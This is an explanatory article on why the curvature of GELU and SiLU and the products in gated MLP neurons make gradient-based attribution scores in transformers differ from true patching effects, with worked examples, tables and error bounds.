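# How GELU, SiLU and gated MLP layers distort gradient attribution through neurons

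## MLP neurons, their activation functions and gradient attribution

Gradient attribution estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. It multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to the part's activation (the number the part computes on a given input) by the activation itself, or by the amount the activation would change under some alternative. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, use it on large language models mainly because it takes little compute, since one backward pass gives the derivative for every part.

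A derivative gives a function's slope at one point, so it predicts the effect of a larger change well only where the function is close to a straight line. Neurons in a transformer's MLP layers apply a curved function to their input, and in most newer models they also multiply two numbers together. Either operation can make a neuron's attribution score differ from its actual effect, and the size and direction of the error depend on the exact form of the neuron.

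### The residual stream and the neuron

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers at each token position. Each layer adds to this vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) follows Elhage and colleagues in calling the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

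Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network) work on each position separately. In its plain form an MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. Leaving out constant bias terms,

FFN(x) = f(x·W₁)·W₂

where x is the residual stream vector after a normalisation step that rescales it. One column of W₁ and the matching row of W₂ make up a neuron. The column holds the neuron's input weights, w_in, and the dot product z = w_in·x is its pre-activation, which is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w_in. Applying f gives the post-activation, h = f(z). The row of W₂ holds the output weights, w_out, and the neuron adds the vector h·w_out to the residual stream. Interpretability papers say for short that a neuron reads from one direction and writes to another.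 The layer's output is simply the sum of what its neurons write, so it makes sense to ask what any one of them contributed.

### Activation functions and gates

The original transformer used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used the Gaussian Error Linear Unit instead, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts, and it then became the standard choice. Its definition comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*:

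GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel arrived at the formula by imagining a neuron that multiplies its input at random by one, with probability Φ(z), or by zero. GELU is the average result. The SiLU, or sigmoid-weighted linear unit, has the same shape with a different weighting function:

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

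Many papers call SiLU "Swish", but Swish is z·σ(βz) with an adjustable β, and SiLU is the case β = 1. GELU is similar to SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel give z·σ(1.702z) as a usable approximation to GELU, which is Swish with β = 1.702 and bends more sharply than SiLU. They preferred a more accurate approximation that uses the hyperbolic tangent, and some models still use it instead of the exact formula.

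Far from zero, GELU and SiLU are close to ReLU. At z = 2, ReLU gives 2, GELU about 1.95 and SiLU about 1.76. At z = −3, ReLU gives exactly 0, GELU about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. As z increases from large negative values, the outputs of GELU and SiLU first fall below zero and then rise. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites this dip as the difference between SiLU and other common activation functions, including ReLU.

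*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several versions of the gated linear unit, an earlier idea from Dauphin and colleagues, in the MLP layers of a transformer. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_value, and so two pre-activations, the gate input g = w_gate·x and the value input u = w_value·x. The neuron applies its activation function to g and multiplies the result by u to get its output.

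SwiGLU: h = SiLU(g)·u

GeGLU: h = GELU(g)·u

The neuron then adds h·w_out to the residual stream as before. The gated layer needs three weight matrices, usually called the gate, up and down projections, while the plain layer needs two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048.

Shazeer's results indicate how much the multiplication contributes to a gated layer. After full training, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with Swish, so the choice of ungated function hardly mattered. GeGLU reached 1.633 and SwiGLU 1.636. A "bilinear" version with no activation function, h = g·u, reached 1.648, about two thirds of the way from ReLU to GeGLU. These are single full-length runs of one modest model, but the gains from gating are several times the variation Shazeer saw between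 repeated shorter runs. He had no explanation for them. On this evidence, the product provides most of what a gated layer adds, so an attribution method that handles curvature well but products badly would miss something central.

*Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant and names Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's first two generations of Gemma models instead use an approximated GeGLU, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an "unconventional" SwiGLU with clamping, which caps values at a limit, and a residual connection. Each MLP block in those two models is also a mixture of experts, in which a router picks 4 of 128 small MLPs for each token (4 of 32 in the smaller model). Neurons in the unselected experts compute nothing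 for that token and receive no gradient from it. All the gated models named here have published weights, and closed models may differ.

Gerstner and Schütze note that when g is strongly positive, the sign of u determines whether a gated neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. They also note that flipping the signs of both w_value and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A positive h therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the direction of w_out.

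### Gradients, patches and the estimate between them

To attribute anything one first needs a single number to explain. Call it L. It might be the logit of the correct next token, or the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. For any activation a inside the model, the gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes when a changes slightly and the later parts of the network respond. The simplest attribution multiplies the two:

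gradient times input = a·∂L/∂a

"Input" here means the activation being scored, seen as an input to the rest of the network.

Activation patching is an experiment and involves no derivative. It needs two prompts that differ in some detail. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used, for instance, a prompt that gives a city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second prompt with Beijing in its place. The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt and stores the activation of the neuron n. Then the experimenter runs the first, "clean", prompt again, overwrites n with the stored value and lets the later layers recompute:

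effect of n = L(clean run with n set to its value on the other prompt) − L(clean run)

This gives the true effect of that replacement, but it takes a separate run of the model for each neuron at each token position. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the experiment with a straight-line estimate:

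estimated effect of n = (n_other − n_clean)·∂L/∂n, with the derivative taken on the clean prompt

Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything the formula needs for all neurons together. Gradient times input is a special case. Set n_other to zero and the formula becomes −n·∂L/∂n, the estimated effect of switching the neuron off; reverse the sign and it is gradient times input. Both scores are first-order attributions, in that they follow the slope at one point out to some other point and assume the slope does not change on the way. (Integrated gradients, by contrast, averages the slope over many points along the way.)

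The direction of the patch matters. Kramár and colleagues overwrite activations in the clean run, whereas Nanda's main version inserts clean activations into the run on the altered prompt and takes the derivative there. If the function is curved, its slope differs between the two runs, so the two estimates can differ too.

Both papers treat the estimate as a first step. Nanda found that it works reasonably well for small activations, such as attention head outputs, but poorly for whole residual streams, and recommends it for generating hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues rank neurons by the estimate and then actually patch the top ones. Here, an inflated score leads to one unnecessary check, but a score wrongly close to zero is worse because that neuron never gets checked.

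### Scores before and after the nonlinearity

An analyst can score a neuron at its pre-activation or at its post-activation, and the chain rule gives the relation between the two gradients. For a neuron without a gate,

∂L/∂z = (∂L/∂h)·f′(z)

The factor ∂L/∂h is the downstream gradient: how strongly L responds to the neuron's output, through w_out and every later layer. The factor f′(z) is the neuron's own derivative. For ReLU it is 0 or 1. For the smooth functions it varies with z:

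GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the normal density

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z))

A gated neuron has one such equation for each of its inputs:

∂L/∂g = (∂L/∂h)·SiLU′(g)·u

∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂h)·SiLU(g)

Attribution patching from a clean state (z₁, h₁) to another state (z₂, h₂) can score a neuron on its post-activation h or its pre-activation z. The post-activation score is (h₂ − h₁)·∂L/∂h. Both values of h come from actual runs of the model, so this score accounts for the neuron's nonlinearity exactly and linearizes only the downstream network. The pre-activation score, (z₂ − z₁)·f′(z₁)·∂L/∂h, also linearizes the neuron's nonlinearity, using its slope at z₁. The two scores agree exactly when f′(z₁) equals the secant slope (h₂ − h₁)/(z₂ − z₁), the average rate of change between the two states. For real activation patching the choice makes no difference, because overwriting z with z₂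 produces h₂. Kramár and colleagues make this point in a footnote and use post-activations for their estimates, because L is closer to linear in h than in z.

Gradient times input also gives different scores for a neuron's pre-activation and post-activation when the activation function is smooth. The post-activation score multiplies the downstream gradient by f(z), and the pre-activation score multiplies it by z·f′(z). With ReLU these factors are equal, so the choice doesn't matter. With SiLU, z·f′(z) exceeds f(z) by z²·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)); with GELU, the difference is z²·φ(z). At z = 1 and a downstream gradient of 1, a SiLU neuron scores 0.73 on its post-activation and 0.93 on its pre-activation.

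Scoring h works well for ranking neurons by the effect of their output. But a score on h doesn't show why the neuron took the value it did, and with a gated neuron it can't separate the gate from the value, since overwriting h has the same effect as overwriting g and u together. Tracing the effect further back, to an earlier neuron or a word in the prompt, means going through the nonlinearity, and every gradient that reaches an early layer has already been multiplied by a factor like f′(z) from the later MLP neurons on its path.

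### Two uses of an attribution

People want two things from these scores. The first is an estimate of what would happen on this input if the neuron took another value, which activation patching can check with one more run. The second is a general description of the neuron, for example that it responds to legal text or promotes verbs right after a subject. No single patch can confirm such a description, because it also applies to inputs nobody has tested yet.

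Nanda makes a related distinction between specific and general understanding, and thinks patching methods inherently favour the specific because the experimenter has to choose the prompts. In his example, an attention head in a four-layer model continued repeated text in one part of the circuit that completes code documentation, and attended to the previous token in another part. A narrower set of prompts could have shown only one of these roles. Averaging scores over many prompt pairs, as Kramár and colleagues also do, makes the estimate steadier, but the average still reflects the kind of prompts used. Gerstner and Schütze instead classify neurons without prompts, using the angles between their gate, value and output weights. This classification doesn't depend on any one input, but it also doesn't show how often each combination of gate and value occurs in real text.

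A gradient score can accurately measure the effect of a small change to a neuron's input but mislead about whether the neuron uses that input in general. If a neuron's gate is nearly shut on some prompt, a small change to its value input has almost no effect there, so the gradient is correctly low. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the neuron ignores its value input on every prompt.

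### An example neuron

One invented SwiGLU neuron is enough to work through the arithmetic of these problems. Its gate input g is either −3 or 2, and its value input u is either 0 or 3. To give the numbers some meaning, one can borrow an illustration from Gerstner and Schütze: the gate weights pick up whether a verb is likely to come next, and the value weights pick up the word "review". Suppose also that L rises by exactly one unit for each unit of h. The downstream gradient is then 1 everywhere, and any error in a score comes from the neuron itself. With SiLU(−3) ≈ −0.142 and SiLU(2) ≈ 1.762, the neuron has four states:

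| Gate input g | Value input u | SiLU(g) | Output h = SiLU(g)·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.142 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.142 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.762 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.762 | 5.28 |

The output is large only when the gate is open and the value is present. When the value is present and the gate is at −3, the output is slightly negative because SiLU is below zero there. A GeGLU neuron with the same inputs would output −0.01 in that state and 5.86 when both inputs are high.

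## Why the slope at one point misstates thresholds and saturation

Suppose one prompt puts the example neuron's gate input at −3 and another puts it at 2. SiLU is almost flat at −3 and steep at 2, so a first-order estimate of the change in its output depends on which prompt supplies the derivative. In this case, neither estimate is close to the true change. The error comes entirely from the shape of the function, so we can calculate it exactly.

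### The derivatives of GELU and SiLU

Both functions multiply z by a number between 0 and 1, which is why the derivatives given earlier have two terms. The multiplier Φ(z) has the derivative φ(z), and σ(z) has the derivative σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the product rule gives

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z)

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + z·σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z)))

The first term is the slope the function would have if the multiplier stayed fixed. The second term appears because the multiplier also changes with z.

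Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, explains the random gate behind GELU as a threshold drawn from a standard normal distribution. The neuron outputs z if z exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. A small increase in z changes the average output in two ways. Where z was already above the threshold, the output rises with z, which contributes Φ(z) to the slope. The increase also carries z past a few more thresholds, where the output changes from zero to z, which contributes z·φ(z). ReLU fixes the threshold at zero, while SiLU draws it from the standard logistic distribution, which is wider than the standard normal, so SiLU bends over a longer range of inputs.

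| z | GELU(z) | GELU′(z) | SiLU(z) | SiLU′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.142 | −0.088 |
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 | −0.238 | −0.091 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.303 | 1.129 | 1.138 | 1.027 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 | 1.762 | 1.091 |
| 2.4 | 2.380 | 1.046 | 2.200 | 1.100 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 1.001 | 3.928 | 1.053 |

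GELU and SiLU both satisfy f(z) − f(−z) = z, and differentiating this shows that the slopes at z and −z add up to 1. The slope at zero is therefore one half, and every slope above 1 on the right has a matching negative slope on the left, where the function dips below zero. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) locates GELU's steepest point by setting its second derivative, φ(z)(2 − z²), to zero. The slope has a maximum of about 1.129 at z = √2 and a minimum of about −0.129 at z = −√2. For SiLU, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* gives extremes of about 1.1 and −0.1, at z ≈ ±2.4.

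Slopes above 1 make the pre-activation score too high even where the function looks nearly straight. At z = 2.4, gradient times input gives 2.64, but the SiLU output is 2.20.

### Local slope and secant slope

The true change between two states is the distance between them times the secant slope. A first-order estimate at the pre-activation uses the local slope at one end instead. For the example gate, which covers a distance of 5, the results are:

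| Slope used | Slope | Change in SiLU from −3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secant slope (true change) | 0.381 | 1.90 |
| Local slope at −3 | −0.088 | −0.44 |
| Local slope at 2 | 1.091 | 5.45 |

The forecast from −3 has the wrong sign because SiLU is still falling slightly towards its minimum there, and the derivative at that point does not reflect the function's rise beyond the threshold. An analyst who took the gradient on this prompt would conclude that a higher gate input slightly lowers the output.

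The forecast from 2 has the right sign but is almost three times the true change. A patch that starts at 2 lowers the gate input, so the estimate is a drop of 5.45, which would take SiLU from 1.76 to −3.69, even though SiLU never goes below about −0.28. The slope at 2 describes the function accurately near 2, but the function flattens out long before −3. With the value input at 3, all these numbers triple, so the neuron's output changes by 5.71, while the two forecasts are −1.32 and 16.36.

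Averaging the local slope over the whole path removes the error, because the average slope between two points is the secant slope. Five points are enough here. At −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, SiLU's slopes are about −0.10, −0.04, 0.26, 0.74 and 1.04. Their average is 0.38, and multiplying it by the input change of 5 gives an output change of 1.90.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradients of a whole network along a straight line from a baseline to the input. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), instead computes the secant slope of each nonlinearity, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The two methods agree for a single SiLU, but they can differ in a deep network because the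 chain rule does not hold in general for average slopes. Even so, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well in most cases.

Both methods need a baseline, and their results depend on which one is chosen. With a baseline of zero, the secant slope is f(z)/z, which is the multiplier, Φ(z) for GELU and σ(z) for SiLU. The second term of the derivative then equals the local slope minus the secant slope. Some attribution rules therefore pass f(z)/z backwards instead of the derivative.

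Scoring the neuron at its post-activation removes this error for that neuron, but the later neurons on the gradient's path still contribute local slopes.

### A limit on the error

Taylor's theorem limits how wrong a local slope can be. If the pre-activation moves by δ, then

|f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z)·δ| ≤ ½·M·δ²

where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative f″ between the two points. For GELU, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives a maximum of 2φ(0), about 0.80, at z = 0, and a minimum of about −0.11. SiLU's second derivative is

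SiLU″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(2 + z(1 − 2σ(z)))

and it also peaks at zero, with a value of 0.50. Using these maxima, the error for any starting point is at most 0.40·δ² for GELU and 0.25·δ² for SiLU.

Near zero, the limit is close to the real error. When a GELU pre-activation moves from 0 to 0.5, the estimated change is 0.25 and the true change is 0.35, so the estimate misses more than a quarter of the effect even for this short move. The error is 0.096, against a limit of 0.100. Far to the right, the function is straighter, so a smaller M applies. Between 4 and 5, the magnitude of SiLU's second derivative never exceeds 0.033, which limits the error to under 0.02 for a move of one unit.

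The bound is too loose to be useful for long moves. For the example gate it is 6.25, more than three times the true change of 1.90. An analyst who already knows both endpoints doesn't need a bound, since computing SiLU twice gives the exact change. The bound is more useful when only one state is known. For example, a SiLU pre-activation can move by up to 0.45, or a GELU one by up to 0.35, with the error staying below 0.05 wherever the neuron starts.

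The bound also covers only the neuron's own function, not anything downstream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found almost no correlation between a neuron's own curvature and the full network's.

### ReLU for comparison

ReLU's slope predicts the change in output exactly when both states are on the same side of zero, but it is uninformative when the move crosses zero. When the pre-activation goes from −3 to 2, ReLU's output rises by 2, while the slope at −3 gives a predicted rise of 0 and the slope at 2 gives 5. These errors, 2 and 3, are a little smaller than SiLU's errors of 2.34 and 3.55 for the same move, so smoothing the corner does not make large moves across the threshold easier to predict.

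Smoothness does make the slope a better predictor for small changes in input near zero. From −0.5 to 0.5, both ReLU and SiLU rise by 0.5. The slopes at those two points predict rises of 0 and 1 for ReLU, but 0.26 and 0.74 for SiLU, so SiLU's predictions are closer. Away from zero, ReLU's slope is exact for any change that doesn't cross zero, while the smooth functions' slopes generally aren't. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GELU is curved for positive inputs too, where ReLU is a straight line.

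Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the threshold problem with a unit that has a bias of −10 and outputs ReLU(x − 10). When x is just below 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. When x is just above 10, the score jumps to a little over 10, though the output is barely above zero. The bias gets a score of −10, so the two scores still sum to the output. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero gives x a score equal to the output, so the score rises continuously from zero as x passes 10.

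Replacing ReLU with GELU spreads out the jump in gradient times input but doesn't remove it. For GELU(x − 10), x gets scores of about −0.75, 5 and 11.9 at x = 9, 10 and 11, while the output goes from −0.16 to 0 to 0.84. In a language model, the −10 can come from other features in the residual stream that lower the neuron's pre-activation, as well as from a bias. A feature just large enough to offset them will get a similarly inflated score.

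### Saturation by one unit and by several

A unit is saturated when its output no longer responds to its input. A single GELU or SiLU unit saturates only at large negative inputs. At large positive inputs, its slope approaches 1, so gradient still gets through. The sigmoid and tanh gates in older recurrent networks flatten at both ends. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT paper, pointed out that these gates' gradients are near zero at very high or low inputs, even though such inputs can be very significant.

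The same paper makes a similar point with the example of a ReLU whose activation is 2 on the reference input and 0 on the input being explained. The gradient through the ReLU is then zero, even though the fact that it is off may be what matters for the prediction.

"Left" in all this refers to the pre-activation. A neuron can read a feature x with a negative weight, and then it flattens as x *increases*. Sundararajan and colleagues use such a unit to build a cap:

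f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat up to x = 2. The slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0 even though x alone produced the change. This violates a requirement that "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different predictions, that feature should get a non-zero score. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement by averaging the slope along the path from x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

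Replacing ReLU with a smooth unit such as GELU or SiLU gives almost the same result. The true rise from x = 0 to x = 2 is still exactly 1, but the slope at x = 2 is about −0.083 for GELU and 0.072 for SiLU, which gives estimates of −0.17 and 0.14. A small non-zero score could be harder to recognise as saturation than an exact zero, and the GELU score also has the wrong sign.

Two neurons can also produce a cap together when both read x with a positive weight:

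f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 4 the two units output 4 and 3. Neither is saturated and each has a slope of 1, but the second unit is subtracted, so the slopes cancel and x gets a gradient of zero. Gradient times input on the neurons' outputs gives +4 and −3, which correctly sum to 1. An attribution graph would therefore show two highly active neurons and no link to the feature that drives them both. With SiLU units, the slopes at x = 4 are 1.053 and 1.088, so x gets a gradient of −0.035, although raising x from 0 to 4 increases the output by 0.80.

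Activation patching doesn't always solve the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output is 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), which equals i₁ + i₂ up to a maximum of 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. The gradients are also zero, which correctly predicts the effect of removing one input alone. But the inputs do matter, because setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. DeepLIFT, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, gives each a score of ½. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but neither score predicts the effect of patching that input alone.

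### Whether trained gates use the positive side

In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) tested how much a gate's unsaturated right side matters in a trained model by building a gate without one. Their MemGLU neuron replaces SiLU(g) with c·tanh(g)·sech(g), where c is a constant. This function peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, so it is flat at both ends. They trained small language models of 9 million and 30 million parameters with each gate, using three random seeds per size. The final losses differed by about 0.1%, with MemGLU slightly better at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger.

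They then changed the gate in the trained SwiGLU models wherever g was above 0.88, without retraining. One version capped the gate's output at about 0.62, its value at g = 0.88. A second let the output decay smoothly, and a third set it to zero. The table gives the average increase in loss (negative log-likelihood per token).

| Change to the gate above 0.88 | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
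| Cap | +0.032 | +0.122 |
| Smooth decay | +0.093 | +0.303 |
| Set to zero | +0.403 | +0.960 |

Every change made every model worse. An increase of 0.960 means the geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct token fell to less than 40% of its previous value. The larger models degraded more, but they were also trained on ten times as much text, so the difference may not be due to size.

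A model trained without the positive tail can learn to do without it, but a model trained with the tail depends on it. The second finding is the relevant one for attribution, which describes a particular trained network. The results also suggest that gradient methods benefit from an accident of SwiGLU's design, because the large positive gate values that the model relies on have slopes near 1. In a MemGLU model, the same values would have slopes at or below zero. For example, at g = 2 and with c = 1, the gate's output is 0.26 and its slope is −0.23. MemGLU models perform about as well, but gradients through their gates would mislead far more often. The clamp in OpenAI's gpt-oss models creates a milder version of this problem, because any value beyond the clamp's limit has a gradient of exactly zero.

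### Where pre-activations lie

How often these errors matter depends on where pre-activations fall and how far they move. Ge and colleagues measured where the gate inputs fall in their SwiGLU models. In the 9M models, 2.7% of gate inputs were above 0.88, and these produced 34% of the gates' total squared output, or 49% after multiplication by the value input. In the 30M models, 5.0% were above 0.88, and these produced 51%, or 55% after multiplication.

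Rossi's measurements come from small GPT-style models with UELU, a piecewise function that he matched to GELU's curvature at zero. UELU is exactly zero below −1.25, exactly linear above 1.25 and curved in between. After training, the pre-activations fell mostly in the curved part:

| Training text | Below −1.25 | Curved part | Above 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Shakespeare (by character) | 4.4% | 95.4% | 0.18% |
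| TinyStories | 20.2% | 79.4% | 0.35% |
| WikiText-2 | 11.7% | 88.1% | 0.18% |

When Rossi let the models learn the width of the curved part, the width shrank to between 0.70 and 1.02, but 74% to 88% of pre-activations still fell inside the curved part. A network trained with GELU might distribute its pre-activations differently, and all these models are tiny by current standards. There is less evidence for larger models. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) plots example neurons from early layers of two models with over a billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, most of the pre-activations cluster around zero, while in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the main peak is below zero.

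If this pattern holds more widely, most pre-activations sit where GELU and SiLU curve the most. Small changes there produce moderate errors, close to the Taylor limit. A jump like the example gate's, from −3 to 2, would be unusual, but the rare large gate values appear to account for much of the layer's output, based on Ge and colleagues' figures. The average error over all neurons could therefore be small even if the estimates for the most influential neurons were poor.

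None of these measurements gives the typical distance a pre-activation moves between two matched prompts, which is the δ in the Taylor bound. The closest is Kong and colleagues' study of a small group of "Wasserstein neurons", whose pre-activations are far from normally distributed. It found that these neurons map fairly similar inputs to widely separated pre-activations, so changing one word in a prompt could plausibly move such a neuron a long way along its activation curve. But the study reports distances relative to the median pair of inputs, so they can't be converted into an error for GELU or SiLU.

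## What happens when the pre-activation is negative

A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation adds nothing to the residual stream and passes no gradient back. A GELU or SiLU neuron still has a small negative output there, which first falls and then rises as the pre-activation increases. A gradient score can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect an analyst wants to estimate.

### The dip below zero

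*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that SiLU is negative for every z below zero and approaches zero as z goes to −∞. Because SiLU is continuous, it must have a minimum in between, which is about −0.278 at z ≈ −1.28. GELU has the same shape, with a minimum of about −0.170 at z ≈ −0.75. As z falls below zero, its magnitude grows while its multiplier, σ(z) for SiLU or Φ(z) for GELU, shrinks. The growth in magnitude dominates at first, so the output falls until it reaches the minimum, after which the shrinking multiplier dominates and the output rises back toward zero.

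To the left of the minimum, the slope is negative, so raising the pre-activation first lowers the output. If a SiLU neuron without a gate goes from z = −4 to z = −2, its output falls from −0.07 to −0.24. The negative gradient has the correct sign for that change, but the wrong sign for an increase large enough to bring the output above its starting value, such as the example gate's move from −3 to 2. On that path, the output returns to its initial value when z reaches about −0.34, and any larger increase raises the output overall. The gradient can also have the wrong sign when z decreases. At z = −0.5 the slope is 0.26, which implies that lowering z will lower the output, but lowering z to −5 raises the output from −0.19 to −0.03.

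One feature can thus get scores of opposite sign on two prompts, even if it has the same positive input weight on both. For example, SiLU's slope is 0.07 on a prompt where z = −1 and −0.09 on one where z = −2. The average score over these two prompts would be close to zero, although the neuron responds strongly to the feature once z is positive.

Gradient times input has a further problem left of the minimum. Both z and the activation's derivative are negative there, so their product is a positive score even though the neuron's output is negative. The table compares an ungated neuron's scores before and after the nonlinearity, with a downstream gradient of 1.

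| z | SiLU, post-activation score | SiLU, pre-activation score | GELU, post-activation score | GELU, pre-activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.26 | −0.004 | 0.04 |
| −5 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At z = −2, the SiLU neuron lowers L by 0.24 compared with an output of zero, but its pre-activation score is +0.18, which wrongly implies that it raises L. The secant slope from zero, f(z)/z, avoids this sign error because it is always positive. It gives the correct comparison with zero, but it doesn't show that a small increase in z from −2 would lower the output.

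These negative slopes are small compared with the slopes near 1 on the positive side, so a single reversed score will rarely rank among the largest. Reversed scores matter more when many neurons contribute them, or when the analyst cares about the sign of a link as well as its size.

### Zero output and inactivity

A GELU or SiLU neuron without a gate has an output near zero both when its pre-activation z is near zero and when z is very negative. At z = 0 the output is exactly zero and the slope is one half. Raising z by 0.5 takes a SiLU output to 0.31, and lowering z by 0.5 takes it to −0.19. At z = −10 the SiLU output is about −0.0005, and a change of 0.5 in either direction moves it by less than 0.001. The neuron is inactive only in the second case, in the sense that small changes in its input barely affect its output.

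Gradient times input gives a neuron near z = 0 and a neuron at a large negative z the same score of about zero, at either the pre-activation or the post-activation. The raw gradient at the pre-activation distinguishes them, because it is about half the downstream gradient for the first neuron and almost zero for the second, but their outputs alone are not enough to tell them apart. Other negative outputs are ambiguous in the same way. For example, a SiLU output of −0.14 can come from z = −3, where the slope is −0.09, or from z = −0.34, where it is 0.33.

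In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a feature from a model's activations) on post-activations, because the residual stream depends linearly on those. For histograms of GELU neurons, they often plotted pre-activations instead, because GELU maps all strongly negative values close to zero, where they form one enormous spike.

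Zero is also a questionable baseline. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is below the threshold. A SiLU neuron that usually sits at z = −1 usually outputs −0.27, so overwriting its output with zero raises it by 0.27 and puts the neuron in a state it may seldom occupy. Setting the pre-activation to zero instead gives the same output but puts the neuron where the function bends most sharply. A dataset mean would at least describe the neuron's ordinary level, though it can fall between two common states and match neither.

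### A closed gate reverses the value input

In a SwiGLU neuron, SiLU(g) multiplies the value input, so a negative gate input reverses the effect of u. The gradient with respect to g contains the factor SiLU′(g)·u, which changes sign at the minimum of the dip. With a positive value input, this gives three ranges:

| Gate input g | Raising the value input u | Raising the gate input g |
|---|---|---|
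| Above 0 | Raises h | Raises h |
| Between −1.28 and 0 | Lowers h | Raises h |
| Below −1.28 | Lowers h | Lowers h |

For GeGLU the lower boundary is −0.75. If u is negative, the entries in the last column flip.

In the example neuron, each unit of u adds 1.76 to the output when g is 2, and subtracts 0.14 when g is −3. The reversal is strongest at g = −1.28, where each unit of u subtracts 0.28, about a sixth the size of the effect at g = 2. With g held fixed, h is linear in u, so the gradient gives the reversed effect exactly for changes in u of any size. However, the gradient's sign may not match the value input's effect on other prompts, where g can be different.

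Gerstner and Schütze found what looks like a real instance in OLMo-7B, a SwiGLU model. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 has a value weight that points towards the word "again" and an output weight that points away from it, with a cosine of −0.85 between the two. Its gate weight also points away from "again". From the weights alone, one would expect the neuron to counteract whatever the residual stream holds about this word. It does so when the gate is open, but reinforces it when the gate is slightly negative.

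| State of the residual stream | g | u | h | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence both for and against "again" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Removes "again" |
| Direction opposite to "again" | Positive | Negative | Negative | Cancels that opposite direction |
| "Again" weakly present | Slightly negative | Positive | Negative | Reinforces "again" |

Strong positive activations often occur on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron suppresses the similar word "again". The reinforcing case occurs, for example, on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word.

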